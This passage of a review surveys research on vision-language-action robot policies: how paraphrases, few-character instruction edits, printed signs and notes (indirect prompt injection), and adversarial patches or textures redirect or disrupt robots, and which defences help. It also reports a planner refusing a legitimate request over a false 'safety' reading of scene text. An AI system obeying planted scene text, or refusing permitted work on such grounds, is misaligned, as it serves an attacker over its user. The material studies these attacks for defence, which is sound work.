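| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% |
| π0.5, VLM frozen in fine-tuning | 78.6% | 39.1% |

Object names mattered most, with success 20 to 51 percentage points lower when the rewording replaced the object's name than when it kept it. Indirect wording also lowered average success, from 83% when the action was worded as in training to about 48% for questions and hints. Training on more tasks did not help OpenVLA-OFT, probably because each task still came with one fixed sentence.

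Newer systems have the same weakness. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on the same rewordings. The policies' scores were within two points of each other on standard LIBERO but ranged from 51% to 82% on LIBERO-Para.

To find out how the policies failed, Kim and colleagues compared the arm's path in each failed episode with the average path of the successful ones. In 80% to 96% of failures, the path was farther from that average than any successful path was. They conclude that the policies mostly misidentified the task rather than performed the right one badly. This is plausible, but path distance can't show whether the arm was carrying out another of the ten tasks or wandering.

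### Tolerating new words and obeying new requests

Tolerating rewording and obeying new requests are separate abilities. A policy tolerates rewording if it performs the same task when the instruction is phrased differently, and it obeys a new request if it switches tasks when the instruction asks for a different one. A policy that ignores its instructions tolerates any rewording but never obeys a new request. A policy that has memorised ten exact sentences can obey all ten and still fail when someone rewords one with a synonym such as "cooktop".

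Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured both properties in the same policies. They gave the robot the instruction for another task in the suite and counted how often it still completed the scene's original task. With c for the success rate under the correct instruction and w for the rate under the wrong one, the share of success that depends on the instruction is

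(c − w) / c

In the Spatial suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task in 96.8% of episodes with the correct instruction and 74.4% with the wrong one, so the share of success lost is 23%. The table shows this share alongside the percentage points of success that each policy lost when one paraphrase replaced the training sentence. Here "OpenVLA" means the original model.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT: share | Loss | π0.5: share | Loss | OpenVLA: share | Loss |
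|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 23% | 1.0 | 27% | 1.2 | 97% | 38.0 |
| Object | 2% | 1.6 | 67% | none | 99% | 15.6 |
| Goal | 100% | 10.4 | 100% | 7.2 | 100% | 36.8 |
| Long | 8% | 3.0 | 39% | 4.0 | 100% | 19.0 |

OpenVLA-OFT seems robust to rewording in the Object suite because it hardly uses the words there. A wrong instruction lowers its success rate by only 1.6 points, so a paraphrase shouldn't be expected to lower it more. Fei and colleagues found the same contrast with their own rewordings: OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99.0% of the time in Object and 53.2% in Goal. The original OpenVLA relies on its instruction in every suite, and rewording hurts its performance in all of them.

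But a policy can rely on the words and still tolerate rewording. Paraphrases did not lower π0.5's success in the Object suite, although two thirds of that success depended on the instruction. Li and colleagues also trained the original OpenVLA further on the same Spatial recordings with varied wordings, which eliminated its 38-point loss. A control model trained equally long on the original sentences still lost 32 points. When the retrained policy got another task's instruction, it completed the original task in fewer than 3% of episodes, so its tolerance did not come from ignoring the words.

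Losses in Goal are much smaller than on LIBERO-Para, probably because Li and colleagues kept the object names. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, lost about 10 points in Goal and 33 on LIBERO-Para.

### Instructions altered on purpose

If an accidental change in wording can alter what a policy does, an attacker might choose wording that makes the robot do something specific. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) tested this under strict limits. The attacker can change only the written instruction, and only before the episode starts. The new text must stay close to the original and still read as the user's request. It can't name the attacker's goal or tell the robot to disregard anything.

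The attack assumes a good deal of access, because the attacker can test wordings beforehand on the same policy in the same setting. Someone who can edit the instruction could also type a different request, so disguising the change would matter mainly where a person or a filter checks the text before the robot moves.

An attack counted as a success only if the scene ended in the state the attacker wanted and the original task failed. The researchers attacked only episodes they call attackable, in which the policy could do the user's task when given the normal instruction and the attacker's task when asked directly.

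| Policy | User's task, normal instruction | Attacker's task, direct request | Redirected, attackable episodes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 96.8% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 82.9% | 95.6% |
| SmolVLA | 88.8% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 94.8% | 93.9% |
| MolmoAct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 93.4% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% |
| Octo | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% |
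| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% |

The attack succeeded in over 90% of attackable episodes on seven of the nine policies, typically by changing two to five characters. The success rate across all tested scenes and targets is lower. For OpenVLA it can be at most about 64%, because the policy often failed at the attacker's task even when asked directly to do it.

In simulation, the researchers confirmed each altered instruction in the same episode where they had found it. For the four policies that generate movements from random numbers, they also kept the random seed fixed. The simulated results therefore show that a harmful wording usually exists for a given episode, but not that it would still work if the objects were placed slightly differently.

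Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested altered instructions on an SO-100, a small tabletop robot arm. They trained π0.5, SmolVLA and a GR00T model on 20 tasks and ran 15 trials per task and instruction, shifting the objects by up to about 3 cm between trials. The policies did the original tasks reliably with the normal instructions, but their success rate fell sharply with the altered ones. The researchers report that redirection also works on real robots. They found the altered wordings on the arm, so the test doesn't show that wordings found in simulation also work on hardware. Each task had only one instruction sentence in training, which probably made the policies easier to disrupt.

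They then traced the effect inside π0.5 for one altered instruction. They replaced the internal state at one token and one layer at a time with the state from the normal instruction, and checked whether the arm's first movements still headed towards the attacker's target. Restoring the state at the misspelt destination word removed the effect, while restoring it at ordinary words such as "put" or "bowl" changed little. This is roughly what one would expect, since only the destination word had changed. The result shows that the error stays at that word instead of spreading through the sentence, but it doesn't explain why misspelling one destination sends the arm to another. Perhaps a policy that has learned only a few destinations maps an unfamiliar word to one of them.

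### Would a direct request have worked?

The attack presupposes that the robot would carry out the other task if someone asked for it openly. Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that it nearly always would. On LIBERO-CF, the benchmark of counterfactual instructions, Fang and colleagues found that it rarely would. These are the rates at which two policies completed a directly requested alternative task:

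| Policy | Scenes | Puthumanaillam and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 95.9% | 1.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 91.0% | 0.2% |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 94.2% | 24.4% |
| π0.5 | Object | 96.8% | 5.8% |
| π0.5 | Long | 83.3% | 15.8% |

The filter for attackable episodes does not explain the gap, because the first column of rates includes the requests that failed. But the two groups chose their tasks differently. Fang and colleagues picked feasible tasks that the policy had rarely or never practised in that scene. Puthumanaillam and colleagues accepted any alternative task whose objects and places were present and whose outcome the simulator could check, so a practised task could qualify.

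This difference matters a great deal in the Goal suite, because policies switch between its ten practised tasks when the instruction changes. It is therefore unsurprising that direct requests have a high success rate there, or that a misspelling can switch the policy from one practised task to another. LIBERO-CF has no suite built on the Goal scenes.

In the Object suite, however, the policies were trained on only one task per scene, so almost any alternative is new to them. Li and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT still completed the original task 96% of the time when the instruction named another object on the table. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report nearly the opposite. Direct requests worked 97% of the time, and changing a few characters made the original task fail in 96% of attackable episodes. Both groups used publicly released versions of the model. Results for GR00T N1.7 conflict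 in a similar way. It went for a newly requested object in 1.3% of simulated episodes in *Encoded but Not in Control*, whereas direct requests in the Object suite worked 96.1% of the time in the attack study.

The choice of tasks can't explain differences this large. The attack study's baseline success rates for π0.5 with normal instructions (96.8%, 98.8%, 95.8% and 85.2% in the four suites) are also identical to those that Fang and colleagues list for π0, not π0.5. Separate experiments are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the study may have taken these figures from earlier publications or confused the two models. Neither possibility would invalidate the attacks, but both are reasons to measure the direct-request rates again.

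For now, the attack is most credible where other evidence shows that the instruction determines which task the robot performs, as in the Goal suite or the original OpenVLA. Where a policy follows the scene instead of the instruction, the attack's success rate is probably much lower than 90%. If direct requests to π0.5 worked only 13.2% of the time, its average on LIBERO-CF, this attack could redirect it in at most about 13% of cases. By the same reasoning, a policy that learns to obey more requests gives an attacker more tasks to choose from, unless it also learns to tolerate misspellings.

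### Cleaning up the instruction

A system can try to repair the text before the policy receives it. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five such defences with π0.5 in the Goal suite. The attacker knew about each defence and looked for wordings that would get past it.

| Step before the policy | Normal success retained | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.1% |
| Standardise unusual characters | 99.7% | 92.4% |
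| Standardise spaces | 99.4% | 83.7% |
| Remove punctuation | 98.6% | 58.3% |
| Correct spelling | 96.9% | 31.8% |
| Replace with the nearest known command | 94.2% | 7.4% |

Spelling correction stops many attacks, but nearly a third still succeed. It corrects words to match a list of known names, so it can miss a badly misspelled word or change a valid but unlisted word, such as "pan", to "pen".

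Mapping to known commands works best because the policy then receives only sentences from an approved list. But the robot can no longer take open-ended requests. In the researchers' example, a user asks the robot to move a mug next to a plate, but the list contains no such command, so the robot puts the mug on the plate. The version they tested always picks the nearest command. If it rejected poor matches, the robot would do nothing rather than the wrong task, but it would also reject more legitimate requests. The 94.2% in the table doesn't reflect the loss of open-ended requests, because the benchmark's instructions ask only for tasks the robot already knows.

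Even for known tasks, the mapping can pick the wrong command. Li and colleagues matched 1,398 paraphrases to the training instruction with the closest spelling, and the match was correct 95.5% of the time. Accuracy was 75.7% for sentences with a changed structure in the Spatial suite, where the instructions differ only in how they describe the bowl's position. In the remaining quarter of those cases, the robot would receive a clear instruction to fetch the wrong bowl.

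A milder approach still accepts any wording. Watts and Cui had a language model derive 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish", from wordings that had worked or failed. Another model used those rules to rewrite each request once, before the robot moved. On tasks π0.5 had practised, this rewriting raised success from 93.6% to 97.8%, and changing "hot plate" or "burner" to "stove" raised it by 45 percentage points on the few requests that used those words. The rewriting made no difference on tasks π0.5 had not practised. π0 gained about 4 to 6 points on held-out tasks, from a baseline of roughly 25%.

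Such a rewriter would probably correct many misspellings too, and training on varied wordings might make a policy less sensitive to them. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, that training reduced the drop in OpenVLA's performance from typing errors and odd capitals from 29 points to 7, although the training sentences contained no such errors. Neither group tested its remedy against someone searching for a wording that defeats it.

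## What can an attacker do through the camera?

An attacker needs only access to the room to put something in front of a robot's camera, whereas changing the robot's instruction requires access to the text it receives, perhaps by breaking into its software. The attacker can display words for the model to read, or a wordless pattern that disturbs the network's computations. Researchers have tested words mostly on planners and other agents driven by a VLM, and wordless patterns mostly on VLAs.

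### Why a sign can act as a command

VLMs learn to read by training on web images full of captions, labels and shop signs. Robots need that ability to obey a road sign or find the right medicine bottle. But nothing in an image reliably shows who wrote the words or whether the robot should obey them, and the network processes them together with the user's request. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when an attacker plants instructions in material a model will read.

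Scene text, meaning words captured by the camera, can mislead the model in two ways. The text can give an instruction that competes with the user's request, such as a note reading "put the fruit in the red basket." It can also make the model misidentify an object without changing the request, as when a can of soup is labeled "tomato sauce."

Planners are the most exposed to written notes in the camera's view, because they output text and can copy a note's content straight into the subtask they write for the controller. A VLA outputs movements, and few of its training recordings are likely to show a robot obeying a written note.

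### Signs for drones and vehicles

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested printed and digitally inserted signs on three VLM-driven tasks. One drone had to choose a safe rooftop for an emergency landing, another had to pick out a police car, and a car had to choose its next manoeuvre. The attacker can't touch the vehicle or see the model's weights, but can query the model beforehand and knows the model's task and standing instructions. The researchers developed each sign on one set of images and tested it on new ones. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted on the new images.

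| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5-8B, no sign | InternVL2.5-8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

On the images used to develop the signs, the highest rate was 92.5%, which the paper's conclusion rounds to 93%. InternVL's rates need to be compared with the columns without a sign, because the model often gave the attacker's answer even then. In driving, the sign raised its rate by only 18 percentage points.

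The researchers also showed printed signs to a small robotic vehicle while another vehicle blocked its path. GPT-4o, working from photographs taken by the robotic vehicle's camera, told it to proceed 4% of the time without a sign, 88% with a sign on the blocking vehicle and 93% with a sign beside the path. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the vehicle to proceed, citing the sign as an indication that it was safe. The model apparently detected the danger but gave more weight to the sign's text.

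The choice of words mattered more than the look of the sign. In the landing task, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 6% of the time with poorly chosen words and optimised colours, 26% with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 73% with well-chosen words in optimised colours. This suggests the signs work mainly because the model reads them.

An attacker may not need to query the model. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who can't interact with the deployed system and doesn't know what the user will ask. Their printed-text attack succeeded 70% to 98% of the time against ten VLMs in simulation, and over 80% of the time on a real ground vehicle.

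### Notes in a robot arm's workspace

A note on a table seems to work less often, at least when nobody has optimised it for the model. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala et al., 2026) tested three VLMs on photographs of a table with fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note below the baskets. The VLMs had to plan a simple task, putting a piece of fruit in the blue basket. The study used 20 misleading notes and one harmless control note ("Have a nice day!"). It combined each note with three versions of the command and three table layouts, and ran every combination ten times on each model, for a total of 5,670 trials.

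These are the shares of trials in which the plan matched what the note's writer wanted, averaged over the three commands:

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label ("Common drop zone") | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Notice posing as system, operator or safety message | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradiction of the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
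| All notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

The control note never had this effect. Each model faced 180 different combinations of misleading note, command and layout. The ten repeats of each combination add little evidence, because the models were set to give their most likely answer each time and so mostly repeated themselves. No robot carried out the plans.

A more explicit command did not protect the models. Notes with new sorting rules worked only when the command specified which food went in which basket. Gemini then followed the note 38% of the time, perhaps because the command now contained a rule that the note could replace.

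Samarakoon and colleagues split each model's success rate into two factors:

P(success) = P(mention) × P(comply | mention)

GPT-4o mentioned the note in its explanation in 35.1% of trials and complied in 76.7% of those, so it did both in 26.9% of all trials. Qwen3-VL-32B mentioned the note less often (24.2%) and complied less often when it did (20.7%). The researchers treat mentioning a note as a sign of attending to it. That is doubtful because the models had to state the basket first and the explanation last, so a model could have read the note, rejected it and never mentioned it.

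### Labels in a simulated home

The plain labels may have failed because they lay on the table and not on any basket or object. Labels can have a large effect on a robot that identifies objects by matching pictures to words. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested this on a simulated household robot that finds an object, picks it up and carries it to a destination. The robot recognised objects with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Requested objects scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects 0.17 to 0.25, but a sticker bearing the requested object's name, such as "cup", could also reach 0.28, so no cutoff would accept the requested objects and reject the sticker.

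The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%). In 37 of them it picked up the sticker itself, and in the other three it picked up a knife in front of the sticker. The robot stores what it recognises in a map of the home, so seeing the sticker once was enough to mislead it. In some episodes it moved away for several seconds and then returned to the place it had mislabelled.

This rate is weak evidence of how vulnerable household robots are in general. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to the robot because they did not expect its original detector to respond to text. They also placed the sticker nearer to the robot's starting point than the real object. The 59 episodes are the only ones out of 1,199 in which the robot, without an attack, at least reached the destination with the object. The experiment does show that a recognition error can pass through mapping, navigation and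 grasping uncorrected. Iranmanesh and Liu suggest checking the object again just before the grasp, but did not test this.

### Do end-to-end policies respond to scene text?

None of these experiments put a sign in front of an end-to-end VLA. Iranmanesh and Liu state that OpenVLA inherits the weakness because its image encoder belongs to a family that printed words can mislead. But misleading the encoder does not necessarily change where the arm goes, because the policy may have learned to rely on shape and position, and fine-tuning can remove most of its VLM's ability to answer questions about images.

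There are also reasons to expect text in the camera's view to have some effect. Groceries carry printed labels, so a policy may have learned to recognise soup partly by the letters on the can. π0.5 writes out a subtask before it moves, and a note in view could influence that subtask just as it influences a planner's output.

A suitable test would put a "tomato sauce" label on the soup can, ask for tomato sauce and record what the gripper touches first. It would need a control label with the same letters scrambled, because almost any unfamiliar patch can make some policies fail. It should also use a policy that changes its behavior when the request changes. OpenVLA-OFT would be a poor choice in LIBERO's Object suite because it relies on the scene there instead of the request.

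### Warning or trap?

Ignoring all scene text would stop these attacks, but robots sometimes need to obey a sign. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this problem trust boundary confusion. The words "turn right" may direct a car around a roadblock, advertise a car park or lead the car off a cliff, and the sign looks the same in all three cases.

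Both errors occurred in demonstrations on a real robot arm whose planner was GPT-4o. In one trial, a user asked for a toy rabbit to go in a box, unaware of a handwritten warning that read "The paint is not dry, do not touch!" The agent planned the move anyway. In another, a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around", and the agent raised a false safety alert and refused a legitimate request. These are single demonstrations, but they show that the same agent can give scene text too little weight in one scene and too much in another.

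The larger tests covered seven VLMs in image editing and robot planning. Most could transcribe over 80% of the text placed in the images, yet the text hardly affected several models' plans. GPT-5, for example, read the text well but usually ignored it, whether it was helpful or misleading. This protects it from simple traps but also makes it miss warnings.

The tested defence calls the same model three times. A reader lists all text and symbols in the image, a judge decides whether they are helpful or misleading, and a planner then acts. The planner follows a sign instead of the user's instruction if the judge decides the sign is helpful, and ignores it otherwise. The table shows how often the final plan followed the scene text, and the results appear to come from the image-editing tasks.

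| Model | Misleading, no defence | Misleading, reader only | Misleading, full defence | Helpful, no defence | Helpful, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 3.5% | 0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 36.0% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 29.1% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

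When the reader was used alone to turn the sign into ordinary text, Gemini and Claude followed misleading words several times as often. A system that transcribes all visible text for its planner may therefore be more vulnerable than one that doesn't. The full defence also led to the right decision in both robot-arm trials.

Simpler defences stop the attacks by giving up the warnings. When Chang and colleagues removed every instruction they detected in an image, misleading text had no effect, and neither did helpful text. Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences on their notes:

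| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Ask the model again whether the plan fits the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Cover all text before the model sees the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text works perfectly here because the task never requires reading, but it would also have hidden the wet-paint warning. The second check has a milder form of this flaw, since a plan that leaves the rabbit alone doesn't fit the command to box it.

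A false warning that looks legitimate is harder to handle. Chang and colleagues mostly used misleading text that called for a different or harmful action, such as dropping whatever the robot was holding. A judge can reject such requests because they have nothing to do with the task. It can also check some claims against the image, and in the drone test it rejected a "Safe to land" sign on a roof where people were standing. But a camera can't show whether paint is wet or a basket is out of service. In the sorting experiment, a notice that the blue basket was disabled redirected GPT-4o in 89% of trials and Gemini in 82%, and a careful person might have obeyed it too. For claims like these, the robot would need to ask its user or be able to verify who put up the sign.

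### Patches and textures without words

An attacker can also use a pattern that is meaningless to humans. The usual method is to adjust the pattern until it changes the policy's output as much as possible across many recorded scenes.

*UniTexture* (Dai, Dai et al., 2026) repainted one object, either a plate or a bowl, in LIBERO's Spatial and Goal suites. A single texture had to work across all ten tasks in a suite. Average success fell from 90.0% to 48.4%. The table gives success rates for the repainted plate, then the repainted bowl, over 100 episodes each.

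| Policy and suite | Normal | Random texture | Attack texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Spatial | 99% | 97%, 98% | 33%, 40% |
| π0.5, Goal | 97% | 97%, 95% | 77%, 72% |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 84% | 80%, 53% | 53%, 25% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 80% | 67%, 62% | 58%, 29% |

Random textures averaged 81.1%, so about nine of the 42 points lost could be caused by any unfamiliar texture. Nearly all of that nine-point loss was in OpenVLA.

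The researchers tried to push the arm upward. π0.5's movements did shift upward, which kept the gripper from reaching the objects. A texture meant to push the arm downward left the success rate at 91%, probably because the arm has to go down to the table anyway. OpenVLA mostly failed, without a consistent shift in the intended direction. All the tests were in simulation, and the attacker needed access to the policy's internal weights.

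A printed patch need not come from the policy under attack. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, developed two versions of a 25 cm square patch using only FastWAM, a world-action model. They placed each one under an object the robot had to handle and tried it on four other policies. These are the average success rates over LIBERO's four suites:

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Attack patches |
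|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5–35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8–41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8–41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3–50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3–26.0% |

The patches' effect depended heavily on their placement. Elsewhere on the table, the same patches left OpenVLA-OFT's success rate at 75% to 87%. In tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object, and in 87% to 90% of the failed episodes the robot still handled the first one correctly. An attacker can therefore choose roughly at what point in a task the robot fails. The researchers report that printed patches also disrupted a real robot.

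Many adversarial patches look like coloured noise, which a person might notice. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026, *Hidden in Plain Sight*) made patches that look like ordinary pictures, using only the movements that the policy returned for each test image. OpenVLA failed in 86% of episodes with a patch developed on a simulator-trained version of the model, and in 79% with one developed on a version trained on real-robot recordings. It failed in 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless picture, so simply having a picture in view accounts for some of the failures. A real robot arm froze while a printed patch was in view and resumed when someone removed the patch, though the paper shows this for only one task.

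### Hardening the image encoder

Developers can train the image encoder to produce nearly the same output with and without a patch. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenVLA in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They generated new patches throughout training and pushed the encoder's output for each patched image towards the original encoder's output for the clean image. A second objective kept the encoder's output for clean images unchanged, so the rest of the policy could use it as before.

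The retrained OpenVLA reportedly resisted both the patches designed in the same study and some that an earlier group had designed. This doesn't show that it would resist later attacks that use natural-looking patches or repainted objects. An encoder trained this way should still read signs, because its output for ordinary images stays the same. The defence would therefore do little against text in the scene.

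Compressing an image can remove some very fine patterns. When Chang and colleagues added faint noise to whole images, Qwen2.5-VL followed the attacker's goal 94% of the time, but only 4% after JPEG compression. That noise existed only in the image file. Han and colleagues made patches that can be printed, and they report that these still work after common image changes of this kind.

### Comparing the attacks

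| Attack | What the attacker has to reach | Knowledge of the model | What people would notice | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered instruction | the text, before the robot starts | trial runs on the same policy | a typing error | unclear even to slightly different scenes |
| Sign or note | a place in view | none, or some queries | readable words | good across scenes, uneven across models |
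| Repainted object | an object the robot will see | the policy's weights | an odd surface | from π0.5 to OpenVLA, but hardly the reverse |
| Noise-like patch | a place near the object | the weights of some similar policy | a patch of coloured noise | to four other policies |
| Natural-looking patch | a place in view | the policy's outputs for many test images | an ordinary picture | between versions of OpenVLA |

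Signs are the easiest attack to carry out and the easiest for a person to spot. They can carry over to new models because these models share the ability to read. Wordless patterns exploit details of a particular network, so one would expect them to transfer poorly. The faint noise that worked on Qwen2.5-VL did transfer poorly, with a success rate of at most 14% on InternVL and about 1% on GPT-4o. The patches by Liu and colleagues are a clear exception.

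The textures by Dai and colleagues transferred from π0.5 to OpenVLA but not the other way. Textures developed on π0.5 cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 26% and 61%, while those developed on OpenVLA left π0.5's at 92% or more. OpenVLA is also sensitive to random textures, which suggests that it is simply easier to disturb.

Success rates are hard to compare across these attacks because each kind defines success differently. Altering the instruction counts as a success only if the robot reaches the outcome the attacker chose. A sign succeeds if the planner gives the answer the attacker wanted, and a patch usually succeeds if the robot fails in any way. Scene text is therefore the clearer way to make a robot do something specific, although some patches can freeze an arm or push it in a chosen direction.

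### Does reliance on the scene make the camera the weaker side?

The comparison between models doesn't support the idea that policies which act on the scene and neglect their instructions are easier to attack through the camera. OpenVLA-OFT has a stronger scene shortcut than π0, yet it succeeded about twice as often as π0 under the patches by Liu and colleagues. The original OpenVLA depends on its instruction in all four LIBERO suites, but a random texture on the bowl still cut its success in Spatial from 84% to 53%.

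Comparisons within one policy give the idea some support. π0.5 relies much less on its instruction in Spatial than in Goal, and the attack textures did more damage in Spatial. But that could also be because every Spatial task involves the bowl and the plate, whereas some Goal tasks, such as turning on the stove, need neither. With the patches, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in about 36% of Object episodes and 71% to 74% of Goal episodes, which also fits the idea. However, it succeeded in about 80% of Spatial episodes, even though it uses its instruction much less there than in Goal.

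Patches probably work simply because any policy has to see an object to grasp it, so removing the scene shortcut would not make a robot immune to them. Robustness to unfamiliar surfaces seems to matter more, and developers can train for that separately.

Against a policy with the scene shortcut, the camera is probably a more useful target than the text. The shortcut might also allow an attack that needs neither words nor a patch. Someone who arranged the groceries as they stood in the soup recordings could perhaps make the robot fetch the soup when its user had asked for something else. A detector for text or strange patterns would not flag the arrangement. None of these studies tried this attack.

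## Does a robot obey prohibitions, corrections and impossible requests?

A robot often disregards instructions, even when nobody is attacking it. People may forbid a task, correct it partway through, tell the robot to stop, or mistakenly ask for a bowl that isn't there. In any of these cases, a policy that acts on the familiar scene rather than the instruction may carry on with the usual task.

### Requests that contradict the scene

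Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, built a benchmark called ICBench from LIBERO's tasks. It leaves the scene alone and changes a few words of the instruction so that nothing the robot could do would satisfy it. There are four kinds of change:

- **Wrong object:** "pick up the white bowl" when the only bowls are black.
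- **Wrong destination:** "place it on the black plate" when no plate is black.
- **Both** of these at once.
- **Wrong spatial relation:** "put the wine bottle under the cabinet" when nothing fits under the cabinet.

The researchers ran π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT on 30 tasks, with 50 episodes for each version of each task. The simulator still scored the original task, so a high success rate is bad here: it means the robot often did the original task despite the contradiction. The table averages results over the four kinds of contradiction, and its last column shows results with IGAR, the study's remedy.

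| Policy | Suite | Normal instruction | Contradictory | Contradictory, with IGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Spatial | 96.8% | 92.2% | 79.3% |
| π0 | Object | 98.8% | 93.5% | 89.7% |
| π0 | Goal | 95.8% | 84.8% | 42.3% |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 97.4% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| π0.5 | Object | 98.4% | 92.8% | 90.2% |
| π0.5 | Goal | 97.6% | 93.0% | 90.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 97.6% | 95.7% | 87.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.4% | 98.4% | 85.8% |
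| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 98.0% | 96.2% | 64.8% |

Without the remedy, the policies almost always did the familiar task anyway. The lowest rate for any kind of contradiction was 76.4%, when π0 was given a wrong spatial relation in the Goal suite. Differences of one or two percentage points mean little, partly because the study may have copied π0's three normal rates from an earlier publication. They are identical to those that Fang and colleagues list.

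Zhang and colleagues call this failure "linguistic blindness". The term fits OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite, where the policy does the same task whatever the instruction says. On the Goal suite, however, all three policies switch tasks when given the instruction for another of the ten tasks, so they must be using the words. A more likely explanation is that they match each instruction to the most similar one from training, without detecting that it asks for something impossible. For example, "Put the wine bottle under the cabinet" is still closer to the wine bottle task than to any of the other nine.

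It is also debatable whether the robot should fail in all of these cases. Someone who asks for the white bowl when there are only black ones may have misremembered the colour and might accept a black one. Ideally the robot would ask, but these policies can't. The benchmark counts picking up the black bowl as an error, but if the request had said "dark bowl", a test of tolerance to rewording would count it as a success. A policy needs to know what "white" and "dark" mean to tell the two requests apart.

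### A remedy that moves attention between words

IGAR stands for Instruction-Guided Attention Recalibration. It adjusts attention while the policy runs and needs no retraining. Transformers often give a few tokens a great deal of attention regardless of what they mean, and researchers call these tokens attention sinks. IGAR identifies them by extreme values in their internal vectors. In selected attention heads, it then cuts the attention on sink tokens in the text to 60% of its original value and gives the remainder, Ω, to the other text tokens:

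Ω = 0.4 · Σ A_s

A′_j = A_j + Ω · A_j / Σ A_k

The first sum runs over the text's sink tokens and the second over its other tokens. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the image, 30% to one sink token in the text and 10% to the text's other tokens. After the correction, the sink token gets 18% and the other tokens get 22%.

The image still gets 60% of the attention, because this formula moves attention only within the text, although Zhang and colleagues present IGAR as a correction to the dominance of vision. It may still help, since the words that carry the meaning get a larger share. The largest gains in the table are for π0, but they are not evidence for the formula above, because Zhang and colleagues used a different version for π0, which the paper barely describes.

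IGAR had little effect on π0.5. It worked best in Goal, where the policies already depended on the words. No policy's average success rate with normal instructions changed by more than 1.5 points, although π0.5 lost 4 points in Object.

The study lacks an important control, a test with harmlessly reworded instructions. A method that made a policy fail whenever the wording was unfamiliar would score very well on ICBench, because the normal instructions are the exact sentences from training. To show that IGAR makes a policy sensitive to contradictions in particular, the researchers would need to show that the policy still picks up the black bowl when asked for the dark one.

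The paper also reports a test of π0 on a real Franka arm, with the task of putting a blue cube in an open drawer. When the instruction contradicted the scene, the ordinary policy often put the cube in the drawer anyway. With IGAR, the arm hovered or closed its gripper on nothing. The paper gives no trial counts. It calls the hovering and empty grasps "deserved failures" and safe behaviour, but an observer couldn't tell whether the robot had simply lost track of the cube.

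### Objects that aren't there

A request for an absent object should be one of the easiest impossible requests to detect. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi looked inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 for signs that the models detect such requests. They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations in LIBERO's Long suite and altered the instructions. One version replaced every noun with the name of something that appears in no LIBERO scene. Others used synonyms, reversed words such as "left" and "right", or deleted the instruction.

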